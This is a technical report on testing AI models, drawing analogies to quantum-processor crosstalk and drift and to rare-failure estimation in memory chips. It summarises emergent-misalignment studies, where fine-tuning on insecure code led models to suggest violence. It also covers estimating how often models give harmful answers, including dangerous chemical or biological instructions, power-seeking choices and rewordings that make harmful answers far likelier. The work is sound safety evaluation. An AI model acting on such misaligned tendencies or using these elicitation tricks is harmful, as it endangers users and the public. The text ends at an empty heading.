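Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a narrower set of examples. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make money quickly. The effect largely disappeared when the model was instead fine-tuned on the same kind of code presented as material for a security course. In simultaneous benchmarking, the original model corresponds to a qubit with an idle neighbour, and the two fine-tuned versions correspond to the same qubit with its neighbour running a different gate in each case.

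*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions, but in only 6% on a broader set of 48. Nadaf repeated the comparison on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B. Before fine-tuning, the model gave no misaligned answers in 400 attempts. Versions trained on insecure code gave them 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, but versions trained on the security-course data, the control, gave them 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. Fine-tuning changed unrelated behaviour in this model too, but the control no longer showed that the apparent intent behind the code was responsible.

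Domingues and colleagues built a more careful test, with 3,202 items covering eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each fine-tuned model, they left out items on the same subject as its training data, much as Sarovar and colleagues defined separate regions before looking for influences between them. For 12 of their 13 datasets, they were also able to train matching controls on the same prompts with good answers.

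They applied the test to eight open models. The controls showed almost no increase in misbehaviour, so neither the test prompts nor fine-tuning in general could explain the changes. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment often misbehaved in very different ways, just as different kinds of quantum noise can have the same average error rate. Because the team trained each combination of model and dataset only once, the results don't show how much the profiles would vary between training runs.

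### Parts that were never separate

Serving fits the definition of crosstalk best, because two customers' requests really should be independent. The other two cases fit less well.

A conversation is useful because earlier text affects later answers. A model should answer a question about a medicine's dose differently if the user has mentioned being pregnant, but the formula would count that as crosstalk. Sarovar and colleagues avoid this problem because a circuit specifies which qubits should interact, so they can look for influences between the others. Nobody can list which passages of ordinary language should affect each other, so the tester has to judge which are irrelevant. People may disagree, for example, about whether an angry exchange is relevant to a request for someone's address that comes just after it.

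Training is harder still, because every task uses the same weights. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) looked for the attention heads most involved in misaligned answers. These heads are small components that move information between tokens. Three of the five highest-ranked locations were the same in every fine-tuned version. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning shifted a model's internal activity in similar ways on training prompts and unrelated test prompts.

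Nadaf tried to block the shared route by removing a few directions from the model's internal activity throughout fine-tuning. He had identified these directions beforehand as ones that separate a reckless speaker from a careful one. Removing them cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions made no difference. But the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in the training data. The unwanted effect and the intended one seem to depend on the same directions. On the superconducting processor, by contrast, the cancelling pulse reduced crosstalk and left the gates working.

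Developers often want the effects of training to spread. They train a model to refuse a limited set of dangerous requests so that it will refuse others it has never seen. A test for dependence would detect this spread as readily as it would detect emergent misalignment, so the tester has to decide which changes are harmful.

The search for influences also assumes that random samples are likely to reveal them, which isn't a safe assumption for language. A processor has a short list of elementary gates, and a gate that disturbs its neighbour will usually do so in a huge number of circuits, so a random sample is likely to include some of them. A model may instead respond to one exact phrase among an astronomical number of possible texts, like the machine that fails on a single combination of settings. Random passages would almost never contain that phrase.

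## How is drift detected, and does a deployed model drift?

The search for crosstalk runs its circuits in mixed order because a machine that changes during the experiment can produce false signs of crosstalk. Engineers call it drift when a machine's behavior changes while its instructions stay the same. Most tests can't reveal drift because they keep only totals. Suppose a circuit succeeds 90% of the time in the morning and 70% in the afternoon. After 500 runs in each period, the tester has about 800 successes in 1,000, the same as from a circuit that succeeds a steady 80% of the time. The usual error bar, about 2.5 percentage points either way, would exclude both the morning rate and the afternoon rate, and more runs would narrow it without revealing the drift.

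The order of the tests can make this worse. If a tester runs all the short benchmarking sequences in the morning and all the long ones in the afternoon, a lower success rate for long sequences could come from their length or from the time of day.

### Finding drift in a list of results

Proctor, Revelle and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting and tracking drift in quantum information processors*, get more out of the same number of runs:

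1. Run every circuit once, return to the first, and repeat the cycle N times.
2. Keep each circuit's results in order, as a string of 0s and 1s, instead of adding them up.
3. Convert each string into a power spectrum, which shows how strongly the results rise and fall at each frequency.
4. Look for frequencies whose power exceeds a threshold that a steady circuit would almost never reach.
5. Rebuild the changing probability from its average and the waves at those frequencies.

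Let x₀ to x_(N−1) be the results and x̄ their average. The power at frequency ω is the square of

z_ω = √(2/N) Σ [(xᵢ − x̄)/√(x̄(1 − x̄))] cos(πω(i + ½)/N)

This compares the results with a wave that completes ω half-cycles during the experiment. The terms mostly cancel and the power averages about 1 if the probability is constant, but they add up if the probability rises and falls with the wave.

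With 1,000 runs, the tester checks 999 frequencies, so a few will have high power by chance. To keep the risk of any false alarm at 5%, the tester needs a threshold of about 16, or higher if checking several circuits. Step 5 would also fail without a threshold, because the best-fitting curve would jump between 0 and 1 to match the result of every run. The method therefore assumes that drift is concentrated in a few frequencies, as it is when the cause is a slow change in temperature or the hum of mains electricity.

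By the team's formula, 1,000 runs give about a two-in-three chance of detecting a success rate that swings between 40% and 60%, and about 1,700 runs give a 95% chance. For a failure rate that averages one in 1,000 and swings between zero and one in 500, the formula gives about 90,000 runs, enough to observe some 90 failures. So it takes much more data to show that a rare failure is drifting than to show that it exists.

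### An ion that followed the room temperature

The team tried the method on a single trapped ytterbium ion. They prepared the qubit, left it alone for between 0.4 milliseconds and 3.3 seconds, and measured it. The result depends on the mismatch between the qubit's frequency and the frequency of the microwaves that control it. Over 6,000 cycles in about eight hours, the mismatch drifted between roughly −0.5 and +0.5 Hz. Its correlation with the laboratory temperature, which varied by about 1.5°C, was 0.92.

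They then cycled 300 times through 3,889 circuits for gate set tomography. Only circuits that repeated the idle gate many times showed drift. This gate, here a series of pulses, had the largest error of the three gates. Its worst-case error varied by about 25% over five and a half hours. Some circuits without detectable drift also failed to fit the standard model, so the model left out effects other than drift.

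For the next experiment, the team recalibrated the equipment during the run. After every sixteenth circuit, they ran a short test of the microwave frequency and moved it up or down by 0.01 Hz, depending on the result. One result is weak evidence of a mismatch, but if the mismatch lasts, the adjustments add up in one direction. They also kept adjusting the length of the pulses and the aim of the detection laser.

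Over 40 hours, no single circuit showed significant drift, but averaging the spectra of all 5,041 circuits revealed a small amount that remained. The idle gate's worst-case error fell from 0.00345 to 0.00040, although the team had also switched to weaker pulses, which may explain part of the improvement. The frequency corrections again followed the room temperature, so temperature probably caused the drift.

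Meanwhile, a measure of the idle gate's average error rose from 0.00002 to 0.00007. Recalibration had removed most of a consistent rotation error, which barely shows in an average, but random errors had increased slightly. Randomized benchmarking would probably have rated the repaired gate as worse.

### What can change in a deployed model

People use "drift" for several different things in AI, and only some of them resemble a drifting qubit. The comparison is this report's own.

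A deployed model's weights don't drift. When users complained in April 2024 that Claude 3 had got worse, Anthropic's Jason Clinton replied that the model file "never changes and is immutable once loaded" (quoted by Simon Willison). However, a company can replace the file and keep the name. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports that DeepSeek has offered several successive versions under the name deepseek-chat since May 2024. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) also compares different versions of a model. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% in the March 2023 version to 51% in the June version.

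The software and hardware that run the weights can change at any time, which is the closest counterpart to a drifting qubit. Servers proved to be a place where drift can happen, although Clinton had earlier written that he saw none.

The inputs a deployed model receives also change, which can raise its failure rate even if any given query is still as likely as before to elicit a failure. Repeating a fixed set of test queries cannot reveal this increase, so testers need fresh samples of real traffic.

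Finally, an agent that keeps notes or earlier reasoning feeds them back into the model, so the same instruction comes with a different context each time. A test that always starts a new session won't show the effect of these changes in context.

### Three bugs at Anthropic

In August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's servers made Claude's answers worse. The company's account, *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), gives the most detail about the first, which sent some requests to servers configured for very long inputs:

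| Where | Share of Claude Sonnet 4 requests sent to the wrong servers |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own service, at first | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's own service, worst hour | 16% |
| Amazon Bedrock, at its peak | 0.18% |
| Google Cloud's Vertex AI | under 0.0004% |

About 30% of people using Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. The routing was also "sticky", so a user who reached a wrong server was likely to return to it with the next message. As a result, some people had a consistently bad experience while others noticed nothing. One of the other two bugs put odd characters into answers, and the other interfered with the choice of the next token.

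Willison's blog post *Anthropic* quotes Anthropic's explanation that its evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. For example, a coding agent that writes a faulty line, sees an error message and corrects it still passes the test. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. According to The Decoder, the symptoms differed between platforms and models, and the team identified the bugs only after many users had complained. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) notes that running one service on three hardware platforms is difficult.

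The misrouting also affected too few requests to show up clearly in the evaluations. If 0.8% of requests went to the wrong servers, a test of 1,000 tasks would have about eight affected tasks. With a normal pass rate of 80%, even if all eight failed, the pass rate would fall by less than one percentage point, well within the sampling error.

A similar episode followed in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints to three changes in the software around the models:

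- On March 4, the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium.
- On March 26, it released an update that should have cleared old reasoning once from sessions left idle for more than an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so the agent kept losing track of why it had made earlier choices.
- On April 16, it added length limits to the system prompt, which made the agent worse at coding.

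Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic's evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first, and user reports again led the company to the causes. The memory bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm it. The company found the effect of the length limits by removing lines from the system prompt and running a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop.

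### Testing whether the model is still the same

Outsiders can check for drift by comparing a model's answers from two dates, or by comparing answers from a company's service with those from a trusted copy of the model. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) collected about ten answers to each of 25 prompts from both the service and the trusted copy. They counted how often two answers had the same token in the same position. If both sets come from the same model, answers should match between the sets as often as within them. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the median chance of detecting a compressed or watermarked model was 77.4%, though the test was much weaker against one mild reduction in numerical precision. In the summer of 2024, 11 of 31 commercial services running Meta's Llama models gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights.

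Later tests cost much less. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" and asked for one token, along with the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens. These values fluctuate between identical requests, partly because of batching, so the test compares their averages. Only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, supply these log probabilities.

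*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) detects changes in a model using only its answers. The method searches for prompts on which two tokens are almost tied for first place, and sends those prompts at the lowest temperature. If the two tokens' scores differ by δ, the odds between them are e^(δ/T) to 1 at temperature T. Increasing δ from 0 to 0.05 raises the favoured token's share from 50% to 51% at a temperature of 1, but from 50% to 99% at a temperature of 0.01.

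The table compares the tests on slightly modified models. The third column is the chance that a modified model gets a higher test score than an unmodified one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last row comes from a later study with a different set of models, so it isn't strictly comparable to the other rows.

| Test | Answers per check | Ability to detect small changes | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
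|---|---|---|---|
| Matching tokens | 250 | 0.67 | $146 |
| Log probabilities | 10 | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| Near-tied prompts | 15 | 0.90 | $2.20 |

Deployed services do change. In the log-probability study, Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 services every hour and found 37 suspected changes in a combined 42.8 years of observation. They counted only large jumps, so there may have been more. Of the 37, 34 affected models with published weights, which users might expect to be the most stable. They found none in a combined 6.9 years of observing OpenAI's models, but by the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as about one change per service every 2.3 years. The later study, which used near-tied prompts, found eight lasting changes among 53 services in 23 days, and a public changelog confirmed one.

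Small changes in sampling are harder to detect from text alone. In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) sent 800 short requests per check and accumulated evidence across checks. They detected a new model, a new version, different serving software and compressed weights at the first check after the change. Detecting a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 checks, or 14,400 requests.

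### Do answers depend on the time of day?

*Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (Tschisgale and Wulff, 2026) is the closest counterpart to Proctor's experiment. Tschisgale and Wulff gave a fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours for almost three months. The scores showed no long-term trend, but their power spectrum had six significant peaks, at periods from 8.6 hours to 7.3 days, which together accounted for about 20% of the variation. Tschisgale and Wulff interpret the peaks as a daily rhythm that differs between days of the week, and suggest that providers may save computing power when demand is high.

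This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the ion. The spacing of the peaks implies that the spectrum covered about 87 frequencies. If the 5% threshold applied to each one separately, chance would produce about four peaks. The spectrum also had no peak at 24 hours, although a daily rhythm that changes through the week could explain that. The log-probability study found no change in the same version of GPT-4o over an overlapping period, but it compared each 24 hours with the next, so a daily rhythm would have averaged out. Running the same schedule on a copy of an open model with no other users would show how many peaks appear without any change in demand.

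### What repeated probes would still miss

A developer could follow the ion experiment's schedule, cycling through a fixed set of queries day and night and storing every answer with its time, server and software version. Sending the same queries to an unchanged reference model would help distinguish a change in the service from a change in the judge. In spring 2026, such records might have distinguished three changes with known dates that users experienced as one decline, but only if some of the queries had resumed idle sessions.

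Faults that affect a small share of requests would remain hard to detect. If a share q of requests goes to a faulty server, the average difference in the answers is multiplied by q, and the number of samples needed grows roughly as 1/q². A fault that affects 16% of requests takes about 39 times as many samples to detect as one that affects every request, and a fault that affects 0.8% takes about 16,000 times as many. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes the same difficulty in detecting a dishonest provider that substitutes another model for only some queries.

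Detection is much easier if a faulty server produces something that a healthy one never does, such as stray characters from another alphabet, because a single case is then enough. If 0.8% of responses show the fault, about 375 probes give a 95% chance of seeing it. At 0.0004%, the same chance takes 750,000 probes. Each probe needs a new session, because sticky routing could otherwise send them all to the same healthy server.

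The time between probes also limits what they can detect. Probes run every three hours can't resolve a cycle shorter than six hours, and they may miss a fault that lasts one hour.

A test for change is also a poor guide to rare failures. Near-tied prompts can detect a single step of fine-tuning that has no effect on safety, but they might all miss a new response to one unusual phrase. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an audit of unofficial resellers, cautions that a passed equality test covers only the samples tested. When a probe detects a change, the developer still has to measure the failure rate again.

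Outsiders also may not know which model the published safety tests covered. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that sell access to their own models, and none published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model in service was the one the company had evaluated.

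## How can a failure rate too small to observe be estimated?

Even if a system never changes, estimating its failure rate by counting takes about 100 observed failures. Designers of computer memory can't wait for that many. A memory chip contains millions of copies of a small circuit called a cell, which stores one bit. *Rare event simulation for electronic circuit design* (Jonsson and Lelong, 2021) gives the example of a manufacturer that makes a million chips with a million cells each and accepts at most 100 defective cells in total. The probability that any one cell fails can then be at most 100/10¹², or 10⁻¹⁰.

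Designers have to check a memory cell's failure rate before they make any chips, so they simulate the cell. Each run gives the transistors small random variations, like those from manufacturing, and computes how the cell behaves, such as how long it takes to write a bit. If writing takes longer than a set limit, the cell counts as a failure. At a failure probability of 10⁻¹⁰, collecting 100 failures would take about a trillion runs.

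### Sampling where failures are common

Importance sampling draws from a distribution in which failures are common and then corrects for having done so. Let p(x) be the probability density of the variations x in real manufacturing, and let I(x) be 1 if a cell with those variations fails and 0 if it works. The failure probability is then

P = ∫ I(x) p(x) dx

We can multiply and divide by any other density q(x), called the proposal:

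P = ∫ I(x) [p(x)/q(x)] q(x) dx

This is now an average over samples from q. The tester draws N samples, gives each failure the weight p(x)/q(x), and divides the total weight by N. The estimate is correct on average as long as q can produce every failure that p can.

Suppose a single quantity x follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the cell fails if x is above 4. The true failure probability is about 0.00003. If we move the centre of the curve to 4, half of the samples fail. The weight of a failure at x is e^(8 − 4x), which is 0.00034 at x = 4 and 0.000045 at x = 4.5. With the shifted curve, about 450 runs are enough for a standard error of 10%, compared with about 3.2 million with the original curve.

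The ideal proposal would produce only failures, in the proportions in which they really occur. Every weight would then equal P, and a single run would give the exact answer. Nobody can build this proposal without already knowing P, but a good proposal should resemble it.

A poor proposal can give a wrong answer that looks precise. Suppose the cell in the example also fails when x is below −4, which doubles the true probability. A bell curve centred on 4 almost never produces such a value, so repeated estimates all come out near half the true probability. A classic method for memory cells has this weakness because it centres the proposal on the failure closest to normal manufacturing and ignores any others.

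*Seeking the Yield Barrier* (Liu, Dai and Xing, 2023) tested seven methods on a column of memory cells with 108 random variables. Each method was run ten times from random starting points, and a run counted as failed if its estimate was off by more than 50%. Four established importance sampling methods each failed in three or four runs. Two methods that replace the simulator with a learned approximation failed in five and nine. The paper's own method, which searches for failures in all directions before fitting the proposal distribution, failed in one.

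### A ladder of easier failures

To design a good proposal, the tester needs some failures to learn from, and these are just what a small sample lacks. Jonsson and Lelong start with an easier failure and make it harder in steps:

1. Simulate 1,000 cells with realistic variations and find a delay that only a small share of them exceed.
2. Shift the centre of the distribution towards the variations that caused those long delays, choosing the shift that makes the weighted estimate least noisy.
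3. Simulate 1,000 cells from the shifted distribution, raise the delay limit, and repeat until it reaches the real one.
4. Draw new samples from the final distribution and calculate the weighted average.

They applied this to a standard six-transistor cell in a 45-nanometre manufacturing process, with 36 random variables. The first three rounds gave these estimates:

| Delay limit, as a share of the real one | Estimated probability that a cell exceeds it |
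|---|---|
| 75% | 1 in 660 |
| 88% | 1 in 7,200 |
| 100% | 1 in 117,000 |

After 8,000 runs in total, the estimate was 9.2 × 10⁻⁶, to within 10% with 95% confidence. Simple counting would have taken about 40 million runs. (That would produce about 370 failures instead of 100, because 95% confidence is a stricter standard than one standard error.)

With a good proposal, rarer failures don't need many more runs. For another circuit, Jonsson and Lelong estimated a failure probability of 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ from 7,000 runs. Estimating a probability of 3.5 × 10⁻⁸ for a block of memory with 2,096 random variables took 9,000 runs. But when the number of variables approached 100,000 and the number of runs was limited, the search for a proposal sometimes failed.

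Multilevel splitting also climbs through easier failures, but it doesn't use weights. Let s be a score that rises as a cell gets closer to failure, such as its write delay, and let L₁ to L_K be rising levels that end at the real limit. Then

P(s ≥ L_K) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ L_K | s ≥ L_(K−1))

Each factor can be large enough to measure. The tester might simulate 1,000 cells, keep the slowest 100, and take the shortest delay among them as the first level. The tester then copies these cells to get back to 1,000 and makes small random changes to each copy, in a way that preserves the realistic distribution of variations, rejecting any change that makes the delay shorter than the level. The slowest 100 of the new cells set the next level, and the process repeats. If it takes six rounds to reach the real limit, the failure probability is about 0.1⁶, or one in a million.

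Six rounds of 1,000 runs would give a standard error of about 23% if the cells in each round were independent. The real error would be somewhat larger because copies of the same cell resemble each other. Counting failures directly would take about 19 million runs to reach a 23% error.

### Rare inputs to small language models

The papers on language models use these methods directly from the literature on rare events. For example, later work on chatbots also uses the cross-entropy method, the source of Jonsson and Lelong's ladder.

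Wu and Hilton (2024) posed the problem in its current form in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, crediting earlier work by Webb and colleagues on splitting for image-recognition networks. They generated random inputs from fixed lists of tokens, such as English words or pieces of Python code, and used small models with one, two or four layers to predict the most probable next token. The rare event was that this prediction was one particular token, chosen as a harmless stand-in for a failure that a computer can check exactly.

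Running each model on 4.3 billion random inputs gave the true probabilities, and the test used only tokens that came out on top with a probability between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 model runs, so simple counting would nearly always have given zero.

Two of the methods use importance sampling. One samples an input token more often if it tends to raise the chosen token's score. It treats each position separately, so it can miss an effect that depends on a combination, such as the last two tokens being the same. The other takes a random walk through complete inputs and favours those that give the chosen token a high score. The first method worked better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones.

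The other two methods extrapolate from recorded activations (the numbers computed inside the model), or from the token scores calculated from them, rather than searching for inputs that cause the event. The better of the two splits each activation into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, so 65,000 recorded activations can yield more than 4 billion artificial ones. This assumes that the two parts vary independently. This method did worse than importance sampling but better than the fourth method, which fits a simple bell curve and barely did better than guessing the same value every time.

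Methods that don't search are still interesting because searching is sometimes impractical. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a summary of the same work, gives the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled string of 256 bits. No practical search can find an input that produces a particular hash, so importance sampling would return zero. But if we treat the hash as random, we can estimate the probability of that output as about 2⁻²⁵⁶ without searching.

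### Scoring an estimate of zero

Estimates of zero also make it hard to compare methods. If P is the true probability and E the estimate, Wu and Hilton's penalty is

P/E − ln(P/E) − 1

"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" penalizes an estimate by 6.7 if it is ten times too low, by 1.4 if it is ten times too high, and infinitely if it is zero. To avoid infinite penalties, the paper adjusts each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a tester wouldn't normally know.

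Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a penalty that stays finite:

∫ (t − P)/(t + ε)^α dt, from t = P to t = E

The small constant ε keeps the penalty for an estimate of zero finite, and α sets how heavily the formula penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. When α is above roughly 1.5, an estimate that is ten times too low gets a larger penalty than one that is ten times too high, and below 1.5 the reverse holds. With α = 2 and ε = 0, the formula is the same as Wu and Hilton's. To compare events of different rarity, Parulekar and Liu multiply the penalty by P^(α−2), so that it depends almost entirely on the ratio of the estimate to the true value.

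They also adapted multilevel splitting to Wu and Hilton's problem. The method relies on small random changes, which are easy to make in a memory cell but hard to make in a text, where replacing one word can have a large effect. They therefore applied the changes to the model's final activations, where the score can be the gap between the chosen token and its strongest competitor. This requires fitting a smooth distribution to real activations and sampling from it, so the estimate will be poor if the distribution fits poorly far from typical activations.

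The best method depended on the relative penalties for overestimates and underestimates. When the two were penalized about equally, splitting did better than the method that recombines activations on the one-layer and four-layer models, and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, the recombination method could do better because it tended to overestimate. A developer looking for catastrophic failures might prefer that bias, but one with limited time to investigate alarms might not.

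### Rare answers to one query

Wu and Hilton's models always gave the same output for the same input, but chatbots usually sample their answers. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) therefore hold the query fixed and estimate its elicitation probability. To show how much a single answer can miss, they first put 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to five open models. Each model produced its single answer to each request by always choosing the most probable token.

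| Model | Harmful single answer | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% of requests | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column is very sensitive to the judge's mistakes. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would find at least one "harmful" answer for 63% of requests, even if the model never failed. The actual judge flagged at least one answer for only 17.9% of requests to Olmo, so its false-flag rate on Olmo's answers was probably no more than about one in 50,000. False flags at that rate can't explain most of Llama's 74%, but the judge might make more mistakes on Llama's answers than on Olmo's.

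To estimate the probabilities with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues sample from a proposal, an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often. They weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Anyone with both models' parameters can calculate this weight by multiplying the ratios for all the tokens. The weighting corrects for the alteration, so the tester can estimate the original model's failure rate without extrapolating from an amplified model.

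The estimates generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples, with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Estimating probabilities of about one in 10,000 took 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples would have only a 5% chance of including at least one such failure. The method also worked for sycophancy and made-up facts, and it helped most where these were rarest.

The gain is modest compared with the factor of 5,200 for the memory cell, partly because these failures were more common. The reference figures also came from only 10,000 samples per query, so the team couldn't check the method on much rarer failures. Long answers also make the weights unstable. If two models' probabilities differ by 5% at every token, always in the same direction, the ratio for a 200-token answer is about 17,000. One such answer could dominate the estimate, so the altered model has to stay close to the original.

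A way to estimate elicitation probabilities with less compute also let the team measure how much those probabilities depend on wording. They had another model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 requests, and many changed the probability by several orders of magnitude. In one case, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ for the original request to 0.28 for the worst rewording.

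### Events as rare as one in a billion

Angell and colleagues need examples of harmful answers to tune their proposal, and these may be hard to get when failures are very rare. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, instead train a copy of the model to serve as the proposal, using a signal that can guide it towards the event before it has ever occurred. The training balances two aims, making the event common and keeping the weights stable. To check stability, the method monitors the effective sample size, usually defined as

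(Σw)²/Σw²

where w stands for the weights. If 128 samples have equal weights, the effective sample size is 128. If one weight dwarfs the rest, it is close to 1. This reveals unstable weights, but not a kind of failure that the proposal never produces.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on more than 300 events with probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹, using GPT-2 Small and a version of Gemma 2 with 2.6 billion parameters. For events in the "Token Presence" family with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, the method took on average over 800 times less computing than simple counting, with the training of the proposal included.

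The estimates are much rougher than those for memory cells. On GPT-2, with 128 samples per estimate, 95% of estimates for events with probabilities below 10⁻⁷ were within about 1.2 orders of magnitude (a factor of 16) of the truth, on average across events. They can distinguish one in a million from one in a billion, but they can't show that a fix has halved the failure rate. The team also chose events whose true probabilities they could establish independently, which is rarely possible for the failures that worry developers.

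### When there are no near misses

Splitting needs a score that shows how close a passing case came to failure. For a memory cell, the write delay can be that score, but whether an agent deletes a database is a yes-or-no outcome that doesn't show how close the agent came. Yang and colleagues point out that the ideal score, in principle, is the probability that the event will happen given the text so far. To calculate it, we would have to sum over all possible continuations. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁷ possible sequences of ten tokens. Before the first token is generated, this score is also the same probability we want to estimate.

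Some failures do come with a natural score. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, study answers that run on far too long or repeat themselves, both of which waste computing power. The length of an answer and its share of repeated phrases are easy to measure from the text alone. Their method, RARETRAP, can therefore use splitting on commercial models without access to their weights:

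1. Draw a short list of random numbers from bell curves, and use a fixed formula to turn it into a prompt. The formula relies on the token representations of a separate open model.
2. Send the prompts to the model under test and score the answers.
3. Keep the prompts with the highest scores, change their random numbers slightly, and query the model again. Reject any change that takes the score below the current level.
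4. Raise the level until it reaches the chosen limit, and multiply the shares that passed each level.

If a tenth of the prompts at each of two intermediate levels pass, and 40 of the last 100 prompts exceed the limit, the estimated failure rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.004. Eshra and colleagues applied the method to ten open models and to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using as few as 200 queries per estimate.

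The random numbers used to produce prompts are like the manufacturing variations in a memory cell, because they have a known distribution and the tester can change them slightly. But real users don't choose their prompts by drawing random numbers, and the estimated probabilities varied a lot depending on which open model supplied the formula. Eshra and colleagues say that these estimates don't measure how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. The estimates are better suited to comparing models on the same artificial prompts.

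### Forecasting the worst query

The methods so far estimate the probability of an event under a distribution that the tester can sample from at will. A developer also wants to know what will happen when users send far more queries than the test contained. Jones and colleagues forecast this from the queries with the largest elicitation probabilities. They first convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

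ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Let S(ψ) be the share of queries with a score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of maxima and minima, shows that the tails of many distributions come to resemble one of three forms. Jones and colleagues assume the one called Gumbel, for which the logarithm of S is close to a straight line at high scores:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the score that one query in n will exceed, they set S to 1/n and solve for ψ:

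ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

The forecast probability is then e^(−e^(−ψ)).

For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.06%, and one in 1,000 has one above 1.1%. Their scores are −2 and −1.5, so each tenfold increase in n adds 0.5 to the score:

| Number of queries, n | Score | Forecast elicitation probability of the worst query |
|---|---|---|
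| 1,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 10,000 | −1.0 | 6.6% |
| 100,000 | −0.5 | 19% |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 37% |

No query in the test produced the behaviour more than about 1% of the time, but the forecast is that a million queries will include one that produces it more than a third of the time.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 queries for each. In most of these tests, they used the probability of one specific harmful answer as a stand-in for the probability of any harmful answer, because the model can calculate it in one pass. They also forecast how often system prompts would lead a model to choose misaligned actions, such as seeking power, in multiple-choice questions. For comparison, they fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. These are the average errors in orders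 of magnitude, so 1 means a factor of ten:

| Forecast | Line through top ten | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Largest elicitation probability for a dangerous answer | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Chance of at least one dangerous answer, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Share of queries above a set probability, from 1,000 test queries | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.10 |

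Forecasts of the largest elicitation probability were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude covers the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The large errors probably involved tiny probabilities, since the average absolute error was under 0.02.

In a more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key ingredient or similar word. The average error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, though these probabilities were also larger. This approach requires many samples, since 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries is already a million answers. Angell and colleagues' importance sampling could reduce that number if the tester has the model's weights.

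None of the tests extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion queries in use would mean extrapolating by a factor of a million, and there is no way to check beforehand that the line stays straight that far.

### When the forecast is too low

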